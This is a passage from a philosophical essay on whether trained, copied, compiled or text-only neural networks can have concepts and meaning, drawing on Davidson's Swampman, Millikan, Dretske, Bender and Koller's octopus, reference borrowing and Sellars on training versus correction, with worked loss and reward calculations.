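The trained network meets Davidson's history condition, because light from the moon affected the photographs and the photographs affected the weights. He would still deny that it has a thought about the moon, since he holds that the content of one belief depends on the contents of others, and this network only sorts pictures. Its training closely resembles the rat's, in that the training program increased the influence of certain inner signals because they occurred when the moon was in the picture. But the rat was hungry, and it is hard to see why missing a moon would matter to the network. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, holds that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them, and denies that computers deal with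 numerical information in that sense.

On Millikan's theory, a network could have a purpose even though it has no evolutionary ancestors. The people who build it do have such ancestors, and she counts their intentions as biological purposes, so the network could get its purpose from its makers. Engineers also keep and copy networks that find the moon and discard those that don't, which is close to how hearts got their purpose.

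The case of the copy matters most in practice. Developers save a trained network as a file and run it on many machines, so nearly every answer people get from a language model comes from a copy. If only the original had the right history, almost no model in use would have concepts. It would also be hard to say which machine was the original, because large training runs use many chips at once and can stop and restart from saved files. It makes more sense to ask about the history of the weights than the history of the hardware.

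Understood in this way, the copy shares the trained network's past. Swampman resembled Davidson only by coincidence, whereas the copy has its weights because of how the moon changed the original's. Millikan can accept this easily, since a newly matured male hoverfly has the purpose of intercepting females before he has chased any. Davidson's remarks could be taken either way. Dretske has more difficulty, because the copy's signals did not get their role from its own learning. He could say that they represent the moon only in the way a thermostat's strip represents temperature, because someone installed them for that purpose. For Proudfoot, the copy does as well as the original if both have the same place in people's lives and a history can pass from one to the other.

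On all four theories, the chance network means nothing when it first runs. Its output indicates the moon, but if it outputs "moon" for a street lamp, nothing in its past makes that an error. Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling a car identical to his own Toyota. The needle of its fuel gauge would move with the fuel level, but it would not represent that level because showing it would not be the needle's function.

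This condition might not last long. Once people relied on the chance network to find the moon, it would have a function, as the thermostat does. Davidson's answer is less clear, because Swampman would learn from interacting with the world, whereas a network's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. After a year, it might have classified thousands of moons without changing. But Davidson says that meaning depends on the circumstances in which people learned and used their words, so he could count a year's use as a history.

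### Weights that nobody trained

Engineers can already produce small networks without training. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose basic operations match what a transformer can do, such as comparing each item in a sequence with the others. Tracr assigns a separate part of the network's internal state to each variable and calculates weights that carry out the program's steps. The researchers compiled programs that count symbols, sort lists and check whether brackets match. In *ALTA*, Shaw and colleagues (2024) added loops and showed how to write transformer weights for adding numbers of any length.

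A compiled adder has a standard of correctness without having learned anything. If a compiler fault made it answer 5 to 68 + 57, the answer would be wrong, because the engineer wrote a program for addition. Since the standard comes from her, Dretske can treat the adder as he treats a thermostat, and Millikan can say that it has its maker's purpose. Davidson and Proudfoot would presumably say that the adder has too little history of its own to mean anything yet. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the engineer's program a program for addition.

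Compilers also make it easy to produce two networks with the same weights and different pasts. Suppose an engineer copies a compiled adder and trains the copy on a million examples. If the copy's answers are exactly right, the measured error is zero and training changes none of its weights. On Dretske's theory, this training gives the copy's inner signals no new role, because they already had the same effects. So he requires that the training explain how the network now works, and having been trained is not enough.

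### Whether identical workings settle the matter

Hilary Putnam, whose work on meaning inspired the Swampman story, called it absurd to think that two people in the same physical state could differ psychologically. This objection is stronger for networks. If an engineer mixed up the files for the trained, copied and chance networks, she could still predict everything each would do from its weights, and knowing their histories would not improve her predictions.

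Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, replies that present dispositions do not determine what a thought is about. Swampman would greet Davidson's wife, but it would also greet a convincing double, so we can say it is thinking of the wife and not the double only if we decide which possible situations count. Excluding disguises, mechanical rabbits at Disneyland and fake fruit on a distant planet as abnormal conditions does not solve the problem, because conditions are normal only relative to some group or past, and Swampman has neither. The same problem arises for the chance network, which might respond to paper lanterns as readily as to the moon. The trained network's past at least gives a reason to count its responses to lanterns as mistakes.

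This is a good reply, but it works only to the extent that the past settles which concept was learned. The photographs the network was trained on showed the moon, but they also showed bright discs in dark skies. Stich's rat and butterflies suggest that a learning history will often leave such alternatives open. A defender of the history claim therefore has to show that the past narrows down a concept further than present dispositions do. The labels on the photographs help her, because the people who wrote them meant the moon and not discs in general.

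Millikan also thinks the dispute is about more than words, unlike the one in William James's story, where campers argued over whether a man had gone "around" a squirrel that kept facing him from the far side of a tree. Her reason is that facts about human beings hold for new human beings because people descend from common ancestors, and Swampman has no ancestors. But she grants that Swampman and Davidson briefly belong to a kind of their own, because their insides are alike. The three networks form such a kind too, so an engineer can reasonably ignore their pasts when predicting what they will do, but may still need those pasts to tell which of their outputs are mistakes.

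Many people find it obvious that Swampman would think. David Papineau replies that a theory of representation is an empirical theory, like the theory that water is H₂O, so it can overrule what seems obvious about strange cases. *Thought experiments and the illustration of scientific reasoning* argues against Millikan that even outlandish cases can shed light on science if they illustrate scientific reasoning. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, object that the story ignores that Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Identical networks are a better test case than Swampman because copying weights is routine, so the case doesn't have to be imagined.

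A language model trained only on text would pose a further problem for Davidson, because it has had contact only with words, whereas the camera network had contact with the moon through photographs. Each of the model's words is like "moon" for someone who has never seen the moon. Davidson allows that some of a speaker's words can be like this, but not all of them.

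## The view that a language model can mean something without initiation

Davidson's requirement that some of a speaker's words rest on contact with things has a close counterpart in research on language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language, chiefly the intention a speaker uses it to convey, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. Text supplies only the expressions, so on this view no amount of text is enough.

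Some writers deny that meaning always requires a link to things outside language. Others accept the requirement but hold that a language model can get the link from the people who wrote the text. On either view, a model could mean something even though no adult ever pointed to a ball for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

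### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk well. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", which is good enough. Finally, a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus cannot help.

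Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus story is no longer a good guide to what a system trained mainly on text will say. One reason is that these models have processed a great many descriptions of bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's conversations. But the claim about meaning could still be true. According to Bender and Koller, the islander alone gives the octopus's replies meaning, and a reader could be doing the same for a model's good advice.

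They also point to research showing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from television or radio. These findings suggest that children need other people to learn a language, but they don't show that past contact with other people is part of knowing one. They are also weak evidence about what a very different kind of learner needs.

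### Uncles, aunts and postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, rather than show, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. They could also recognize a postage stamp made of clear glass, even if they had never imagined one, because they know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a term's meaning depends mainly on its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery.

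On the conceptual role view, someone who can make the inferences that connect "uncle" to related words has the concept of an uncle, even if she has never met one. Leaving aside uncles by marriage, anyone who has the concept can infer from "Tom is Mia's uncle" that Tom is male and is a brother of one of Mia's parents. If she hears that Mia's mother has a brother called Sam, she can also infer that Sam is Mia's uncle. "Parent", "brother" and "male" have inferential roles of their own, and a change in one affects the rest. If people began to count step-parents as parents, the step-parents' brothers would become uncles.

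In a network, such relations can hold among the lists of numbers, called vectors, that it uses for words. In a toy example, the first number stands for sex, the second for generation, and the third for whether the relation runs through a sibling:

father = (1, 1, 0)

mother = (−1, 1, 0)

uncle = (1, 1, 1)

aunt = (−1, 1, 1)

Subtracting "father" from "uncle" and adding "mother" gives (−1, 1, 1), the vector for "aunt". Piantadosi and Hill cite research on similar analogies in real networks, where the vectors are much longer and nobody chose the numbers.

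Proponents of this view think we should look for meaning in how a model's internal states relate to each other. Training the model to predict the next word produced those states, but this leaves open how they relate to each other now. The training data and the layout of the network leave it open too. So the remark that a model only predicts words doesn't settle whether it has the concept of an uncle.

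Piantadosi and Hill also explain why predicting text might produce the right relations. People's concepts helped cause the text they wrote, so it might be possible to infer the concepts from the text, as a theorist can infer gravity from the movements of the moon. In some physical systems with several changing quantities, a record of one quantity over time is enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained on text had recovered much of how colours are arranged by similarity.

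If having a concept is just having states with the right relations, the history claim is false, even in Davidson's version. A network whose weights came from a random-number generator would have the same concepts as a trained network with identical weights. The agreement claim would also be false, because a thinker's states could have the right relations even if nobody agreed with her. In the town that teaches "teal" from a card, the card would help cause people's concept but wouldn't be part of what makes it that concept.

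### One pattern, many readings

The family example also shows a weakness in relying on relations alone. If someone swaps "uncle" with "aunt", "brother" with "sister", "father" with "mother" and "male" with "female", every inference is still correct, so this small set of relations doesn't determine which words are for men. Adding more words helps, since men grow beards and mothers give birth. But perhaps one could swap those words too, and it isn't clear that adding words would ever rule out every swap.

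*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a similar objection about "and", which ought to be an easy case for conceptual role because it doesn't refer to anything. From two sentences, one may infer the sentence that joins them with "and", and from the joined sentence, one may infer either part. An electronic circuit called an AND-gate has the same pattern. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. But the 1s and 0s could stand for true and false, or for bright and dim. If 1 is read as "false" and 0 as "true", the same gate computes "or". The paper concludes that a model's "and" expresses the concept of *and* only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

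Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a single gate has almost no conceptual role. On their account, a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with other symbols, including those for true and false. These extra relations help, just as mentioning beards helps distinguish "uncle" from "aunt", but they still leave some swaps possible. A better answer is that a few links between words and things might rule out the remaining swaps. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which models trained on text needed only a few such links to match their structure to the real one. Similarly, once a learner knows which word refers to men, it can work out the other family words.

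That answer gives up the idea that relations among internal states are enough to determine meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) has the same difficulty. It dismisses the demand for "grounded meaning" as misguided, but draws on the linguist Mańczak, who held that people can define most words using other words only if they take the meanings of some words as self-evident. Piantadosi and Hill are in a better position, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role and claim only that models have some of the meaning that people have.

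Critics also doubt that models have the right kind of role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory applies to them, because their processing does not resemble the inferences the theory describes. Researchers could test this by examining models' internal states, as Piantadosi and Hill recommend. A deeper problem comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an inference as a move in a social practice. Someone who asserts that Tom is Mia's uncle commits herself to his being male, and other people can hold her to it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this account to language models and concludes that they generate candidate moves, while people determine the standing of those moves. If Brandom is right, a description of a model's vectors could not by itself show that the model has the concept of an uncle.

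### Reference at second hand

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words need a connection with things, but argue that one user can pass this connection to another. In their main example, Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his one substantial belief about him fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

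The explanation comes from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone names a person or a kind of thing, and others learn the name from the namer and pass it on. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a speaker can use "zebra" to talk about zebras because she is part of a chain of communication that began with zebras, perhaps before she was born.

Putnam argued for a similar view with two examples. In the first, a speaker can't tell elms from beeches and defers to people who can. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she still says something false. In the second, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ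 on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each population had used it for. So a word's conceptual role, or at least the part inside the speaker's head, does not determine its reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text used to train a language model is more than bare form, because the people who wrote it used words to refer to things, as when they used "Peano" to refer to Peano. This history connects the text with those things even if the model has no access to that history. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too, though Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that it belongs.

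Luke's case is easier than the model's, because he already speaks English. He knows that people have names and that mathematicians prove things, so he has to borrow only one name, while a model has to borrow all its words at once. Williams could object that the model has none of the background that makes borrowing possible. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case closer to the model's. They imagine Izzy, who has been isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with no contact with the outside world except a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He eventually writes "Get me out of here!" and makes the same mistake as Luke about Peano. It seems natural to say that he has joined the community and is referring to Peano.

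Izzy is a strong case against Davidson because hardly any of Izzy's words rest on contact with the things they stand for. He is weaker evidence that initiation is unnecessary, because he exchanges messages with people on a screen, and that may have been his initiation. A closer parallel to a model that has only predicted text would be someone who read the screen for years before he could send anything, and it is less obvious whether he would mean anything by what he sent.

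If the borrowing argument works, a speaker needs neither initiate training nor any past dealings with the things she talks about. The argument fits well with the teaching-practice claim, since what "beech" refers to depends on how other people use and correct the word, and it is compatible with the agreement claim. It also keeps a thin version of the history claim, because the model's words must have come down the chain. A network with randomly generated weights would fail that condition, as the ants do.

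Borrowing a word's reference also isn't enough to have the concept. Someone may refer to elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) therefore combines borrowing with relations. Rhee accepts that a model's words may inherit reference, but thinks this doesn't explain how the model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. On Rhee's account, people use the name differently when they write about each city, and training encodes those differences as relations among vectors, which make the inherited word usable.

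### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Kripke added a condition that poses a problem for language models. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as whoever he heard it from. Kripke would not meet this condition if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history is not enough to fix what it refers to without the right intentions. Every event in the history of "water" that involved H₂O also involved oxygen, so the history alone does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word's reference did not require deference to other speakers, but he has doubts about whether either condition holds.

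The point about oxygen is good and resembles Stich's problem about what a rat's brain state indicates. But it is more about how "water" first got its reference than about how anyone borrows that reference later. A later speaker only has to keep using the word as earlier speakers did, whatever made it refer to H₂O.

It is harder to say whether carrying on requires an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think any required intention must be slight, since children refer to things without being able to say anything coherent about reference. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it could not, though they allow intentions to be implicit. On their view, a speaker means the animal by "bat" if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of a cricket bat, explains why she says the word. They argue that a model has the same vector for "bat" in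 every context, so nothing inside it could make the word mean one rather than the other.

This is a mistake about how language models work. A model starts with the same vector for every "bat", but it repeatedly combines that vector with information from the surrounding words, so it has different internal states for a bat in a cave and a bat at a cricket match. These states affect which words it produces next. A model can also handle Kripke's aardvark example. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the model can use the name for the aardvark in that conversation and for the emperor in others. In Kripke's account, a speaker's intention distinguishes continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one, and a model seems to have something that plays the same role.

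It doesn't follow that the model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that its states carry information only about sequences of tokens, the numbered pieces into which a program divides the text. The same kind of network could process data about proteins, and it could not detect the difference. But a nerve cell cannot detect whether the signals it receives began in an eye or an ear, and people can still think about what they see.

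Another approach does without the model's intentions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, 2024) explores a comparison between language models and photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if the training text had come from speakers of English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation, the model would have ended up with the same weights. That is true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks from a book in English\*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that its copies have meaning. Their other, stronger objection is that a photocopier preserves a whole text, whereas a model writes new ones and could even coin a name nobody had used before.

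Jessica Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, holds that human words get their meaning partly from speakers' beliefs and intentions and partly from the language itself, and that a model's words get theirs only from the language. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that a model depends on content that people have already connected with the world, but they conclude that nobody should credit it with understanding. Their description also fits Luke, who depended on other people for his connection with Peano, although Luke, unlike a model, has first-hand connections with many other things.

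### An octopus with photographs

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained on text alone, and grant that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs. Many current models train on images as well as text, and some learn to use tools or control robots. Suppose the octopus received labelled photographs of the islands, then practised fetching coconuts with a mechanical arm on the beach. It would be odd to insist that it still didn't know what "coconut" referred to.

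Adding a camera or an arm to a language model does not always give its internal states anything new to refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for that reason. This is close to the theories of Dretske and Millikan. If a language model merely passes commands to a separate system that moves a robot, the robot's movements don't give the model's states any new reference. In recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, by contrast, training combines language and images with the robot's bodily positions and actions, so training selects some internal states because they help the robot succeed.

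Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model doesn't need images or a body either to mean something. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Further training a chatbot to give accurate answers favours states that carry the information it needs, and the accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium. On this view, a model trained only on text could refer to things without intending to borrow anyone's words. The view keeps a version of the history claim because it requires a history of selection, but that history need not include initiation into a practice.

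Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that the content of a model's states may not match any human concept. A model may track features that help it predict text or obtain reward but that people have no word for. Its word "elm" might then refer to elms because people use it that way, while the internal state that produces the word tracks something slightly different.

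## Whether machine training corrects a learner or only adjusts a mechanism

Training favours internal states that carry useful information, as teaching does. When a child calls a bowl a cup, an adult says "No, that's a bowl", and the child does better next time. Similarly, if a network gives "cup" too high a score for a picture of a bowl, a program changes its weights, and the score is lower next time. But a clockmaker who turns a screw on a slow clock also makes it more accurate, and nobody thinks she has corrected a belief the clock held about the time. Following what the training program does with a single example helps to decide whether a network is more like the child or the clock.

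### One step of training

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. For each photograph, it produces a score z for "cat" and another for "dog". The program turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(cat) = e^z(cat) ÷ (e^z(cat) + e^z(dog))

If the scores are 1 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73.

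Someone has labelled this photograph "cat", so the target y is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The program measures the error with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ y log p

The sign Σ means adding up y log p over all the categories, and log is the natural logarithm. Only "cat" contributes to the loss, because y is 0 for "dog", so the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. If the network had given "cat" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been about 0.01.

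The program then works out how the loss would change if each score changed slightly. For any category, log p is the score minus the logarithm of the total, and the targets add up to 1, so the loss equals log(Σ e^z) − Σ y z. The rate at which it changes with each score, called the gradient, is therefore

p − y

This is −0.73 for "cat" and 0.73 for "dog". Shifting the weights to lower the loss therefore raises the score for "cat" and lowers the score for "dog". The program also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights that produced those scores. As p gets closer to y, the adjustments get smaller.

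The label contributes only a 1 and a 0 to this calculation. A teacher might tell a child to look at the animal's ears, but the program has no information about why the photograph shows a cat or what the network missed. But teachers often just say "No, cat", so this difference alone doesn't show that the network isn't a learner.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose an engineer trains a second network after swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the data. She also swaps the starting weights of the two output units and keeps everything else the same, including the order of the photographs. For the first photograph, the second network's score for "dog" equals the first network's score for "cat", and vice versa. Since the labels are swapped too, so are the two values of p − y, and each output unit gets the adjustment that the other got in the first network. The earlier layers are adjusted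 using the sum of the signals passed back from both units, which is the same in either order. After the first photograph, the two networks therefore still differ only in that the weights of their output units are swapped, and by the same reasoning this is still the only difference at the end of training.

The second network outputs "dog" when it is shown a cat, which matches its training labels but is wrong in English. The engineer could fix this without changing any weights, by editing the file that names the output units. The training calculation works equally well with either set of labels, so an output unit gets the meaning "cat" from how people label the data and use the results.

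Both networks can still tell cats from dogs, and no edit to a list of names could give them that ability. So the swap supports the teaching-practice claim about words but doesn't settle whether either network has the concept of a cat. It doesn't support the history claim, because the engineer's edit changes what the outputs mean from now on without changing the network's past.

### Four cups and a bowl

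People who label pictures for training, called annotators, don't always agree. Suppose five of them look at a picture of a small round vessel without a handle. Four label it "cup" and one labels it "bowl". The developers could use the proportions as the target, 0.8 for "cup" and 0.2 for "bowl", or they could use the majority label, which makes the target 1 and 0. The loss depends on which they choose:

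| Target | Loss if the network gives "cup" 0.8 | Loss if it gives "cup" 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Majority label (1 and 0) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

With the proportions as the target, the network can do no better than 0.8 and 0.2, even though the loss is still 0.50. With the majority label as the target, an output of 0.8 for "cup" gives a smaller loss, 0.22, but the program keeps pushing that output towards 1, and the dissenting annotator has no influence on the result. The size of the loss therefore does not measure how mistaken the network is.

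The proportions record what people say about this picture, but they don't make it 80% likely that the vessel is a cup. The dissenter may have clicked on the wrong button, the vessel may be a borderline case about which competent speakers differ, or she may be the only one who noticed that it is a foot wide. The network's target and adjustment are the same in all three cases. If the five people were in a room, the other four would probably ask her why she had said "bowl", and her answer could change their minds.

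Treating the annotators' majority label as correct is often reasonable. If each of five annotators is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if four of them tend to make the same mistake, the majority label will contain that mistake and the network will learn it.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between an internal and an external view of rules. People who take part in a practice follow its norms, while an outside observer can describe the same behaviour as a set of dispositions. The annotators took the internal view. Each was trying to label the vessel correctly, so their labels are more than a record of what people say. But the training program has only a data file that lists "cup" four times and "bowl" once, which gives only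 the external view.

### Predicted words, preferred replies and checked answers

A language model's basic training uses the same loss, with the next word in a text as the label. If 9 out of 100 writers in some context say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model does best by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.09. The loss treats a writer's false word as the right answer wherever it occurs. But the word will be "Canberra" in an encyclopedia, or in the comments of a teacher who has just marked "Sydney" wrong. To predict both these and a confused pupil's answer, a model has to keep track of which answer is right and who is likely to give it. The training texts contain many corrections, but their writers were correcting one another, not the model.

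Developers usually continue with preference training. An annotator sees two replies, A and B, and chooses the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r, so that

probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores.

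*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly because their judgements matched the researchers' own. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, where random choices would have given 50%. If every comparison were equally hard, about 84% of contractors would have preferred the more popular reply, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The reward model would then fit these preferences best by scoring that reply about 1.7 higher. As with the vessel, the score does not show whether the minority had different tastes or had spotted a mistake.

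Reward scores also have no threshold above which a reply is correct, since adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. If one reply names Sydney as Australia's capital and the other names Melbourne, both are wrong, but an annotator who has to choose will still pick one. Many annotators prefer true replies because they are true, but they reward what they take to be true, so a convincing false reply can beat a true one that is clumsily written.

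Some rewards come from an automatic checker, with no annotator involved. For 68 + 57, a checker might give a reward of 1 for the answer 125 and 0 for anything else. In the simplest method, the training program changes the scores of the possible answers in proportion to

(R − b)(s − p)

where R is the reward, b is the average reward for such attempts, and s is 1 for the answer the model gave and 0 for the others. This has the same form as the adjustment for labelled photographs, but with the model's own answer in place of the label. If the reward is above average, the answer becomes more likely, and if it is below average, the answer becomes less likely. A model that answers 115 gets no information about what it should have said.

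Here we can much more naturally say that the reward tracks what is correct, because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A checker can accept an answer that nobody had thought of, as proof checkers now do with proofs found by AI. But somebody has to decide what the checker should accept. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists and tests it on ten lists. A function that merely stores the ten sorted lists would pass, but she would say that it doesn't sort. Her tests are a finite set of examples that many functions fit.

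A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies explicit rules to every step. Still, if a faulty chip made it accept "68 + 57 = 5", mathematicians would repair the machine rather than revise arithmetic. They can do this because they agree on such simple steps, and this agreement helps make the checker a standard for addition.

### Trainers and trainees

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a kind of behaviour between obeying a rule and merely happening to fit it. He needed this category to avoid a regress. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would first have to understand those rules, which would require another language whose rules she had already learned.

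In his account of linguistic rules in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars distinguishes rules about what people ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. The rule that a clock ought to strike on the hour, for example, gives the owner a reason to wind it but is not an instruction to the clock. Similarly, children ought to call red things "red". Parents understand this, so they encourage some of a child's responses and discourage others. The child comes to say "red" of red things because her parents have a standard in mind, though she doesn't yet have it in mind herself.

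Sellars's account helps with a question that *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) raises about the builders in the *Brown Book*. With some reinforcement, a child in that society can associate the sound "slab" with a kind of carrying she could already do. For the bricklayer, the word refers to slabs whether or not the child knows this, but it isn't obvious what the child is doing. On Sellars's account, her behaviour fits the bricklayer's rule because the bricklayer grasps the rule, though she isn't obeying it yet.

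Sellars's account also seems to describe a network that learns from labelled pictures. The annotators applied a standard for calling something a cup, and that is why the network answers "cup" when it does. This makes the network more than a mechanism that happens to match human usage. But the same would be true of a dog trained to fetch cups on command, so it can't be enough for having the concept of a cup.

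Sellars requires speakers to do more than name things correctly. They must also move from one sentence to another, as from "This is red" to "This is coloured", and from sentences to actions, as when someone says "I'll close the window" and then closes it. A network that only sorts photographs does neither. A language model constantly moves from sentence to sentence, and it can move from sentences to actions when its developers give it tools, for instance if it writes that it will delete a file and then deletes it.

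For Sellars, trainees also become trainers. A girl who has learned "red" from her parents will later correct her little brother's use of the word, and sometimes her own, by the same standard her parents used. Developers now often use language models to grade other models' replies during training, so a network can also do the trainer's job. But this doesn't prove that the network grasps the standard, since its grading may itself be behaviour that fits a standard only people have in mind.

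### Whether a network can take part

According to Floridi and colleagues, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann thinks preference training already involves language models in practices governed by norms, which would give their words meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. Floridi and colleagues reply that being used by people within such a practice is different from participating in it, because participation requires experience, intentionality and accountability.

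In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio makes the most detailed case against treating networks as participants. He argues that people determine the standing of a model's outputs, and that an output nobody takes up has none. He also argues that only people answer for what happens when someone acts on an output. If a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a model invented, the judge will fine the lawyer, not the model. Fenoglio accepts that the output was wrong, but he denies that it was the model's mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. He thinks that more capable models only make people more likely to forget this.

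Fenoglio is right about who gets fined, but being answerable for a mistake is different from making one. If an apprentice baker misreads an order and ices the wrong name on a cake, the shop refunds the customer, but the apprentice made the mistake. Fenoglio could answer that the apprentice is open to challenge. His employer can ask him why he wrote "Karen", and he can check the order and admit that it says "Karin". But people also challenge language models, which check their answers and sometimes withdraw them. If this counts in the apprentice's case, a critic needs to explain why the model's case is different.

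Fenoglio explains that his criterion is "not behavioral but positional". To make a commitment, one must have a position in a practice whose members challenge and sanction one another, and a system's behaviour cannot show that it has such a position. He applies this to research in which models report on their own internal states with some accuracy. He says that such a report, however accurate, is an effect of the model's states and not a commitment. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position they lack.

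Fenoglio's criterion suits promising and testifying better than it suits adding. Suppose two countries use copies of the same model, but only one changes its laws and customs so that people hold the model to its word. It makes sense that the model's promises would then be binding only in that country. But the criterion also implies that a forgotten carry would be the model's own mistake in that country and nobody's mistake in the other, which is much harder to believe.

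*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), which draws on Sellars, suggests a more useful test. It holds that language depends on public standards that have authority over speakers, but that speakers must also be able to dispute and negotiate that authority. Machine training allows no dispute. If an annotator accidentally labels a cup "bowl", the program adjusts the weights towards "bowl", however good the network's grounds for "cup" were. A child who is told that a cup is a bowl can protest that she drinks out of it.

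In conversation, however, a language model can dispute a correction. If a user insists that 68 + 57 is 115, the model can redo the sum and stand by 125. But its weights don't usually change during a conversation, so accepting a correction will not by itself affect how it answers the next user. When a teacher corrects a child, the child can both assess the correction and be changed by it. For a language model, these mostly happen at different times, because it has no chance to object during training. There is some overlap, since rewards for correct answers can train a model to check its work, and developers may later use conversations as training data. Still, neither training nor conversation corrects a model in the full sense in which a teacher corrects a child.

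Another argument for including networks starts from what leads people to interpret instructions alike. No instruction specifies how to carry it out in every situation. Someone who hears "put the cups away" will stack them on a shelf in a café and lock them in a cabinet in a museum, because she shares a culture and many habits with the person who asked. Training data could capture some of what they share by including the instruction, what various people did in response in various places, and facts about those people. If the data showed that the annotator who said "bowl" was a potter, a network could learn that potters tend to classify such vessels differently. Her label, which the majority vote had discarded, would then be informative.

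This would let a network match human judgement much more closely, including in situations that nobody had listed. But it would be learning who says what and where. To be a party to people's agreement, rather than just predict it well, a network would have to be able to count as a dissenter, so that its disagreement with the potter gave people some reason to look at the vessel again. This already happens in some fields, such as medicine, where a doctor may look again at a scan because a program has flagged it. But a doctor might also take a second look because of an unexpected thermometer reading, so being worth consulting doesn't make something a party to an agreement either.

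In *Alone Together*, Ondřej Beran (2026) concludes that a conversation with a chatbot may fail because of people's attitudes towards it, and not necessarily because of something it lacks. He asked ChatGPT for songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria". It handled the words competently, but its suggestions mostly missed what he was after. He admits that the request was unfair, since he could hardly explain the mood himself. But friends often talk about music in equally obscure terms, and he thinks they manage because they trust each other to be getting at something. He doesn't approach a chatbot with that trust.

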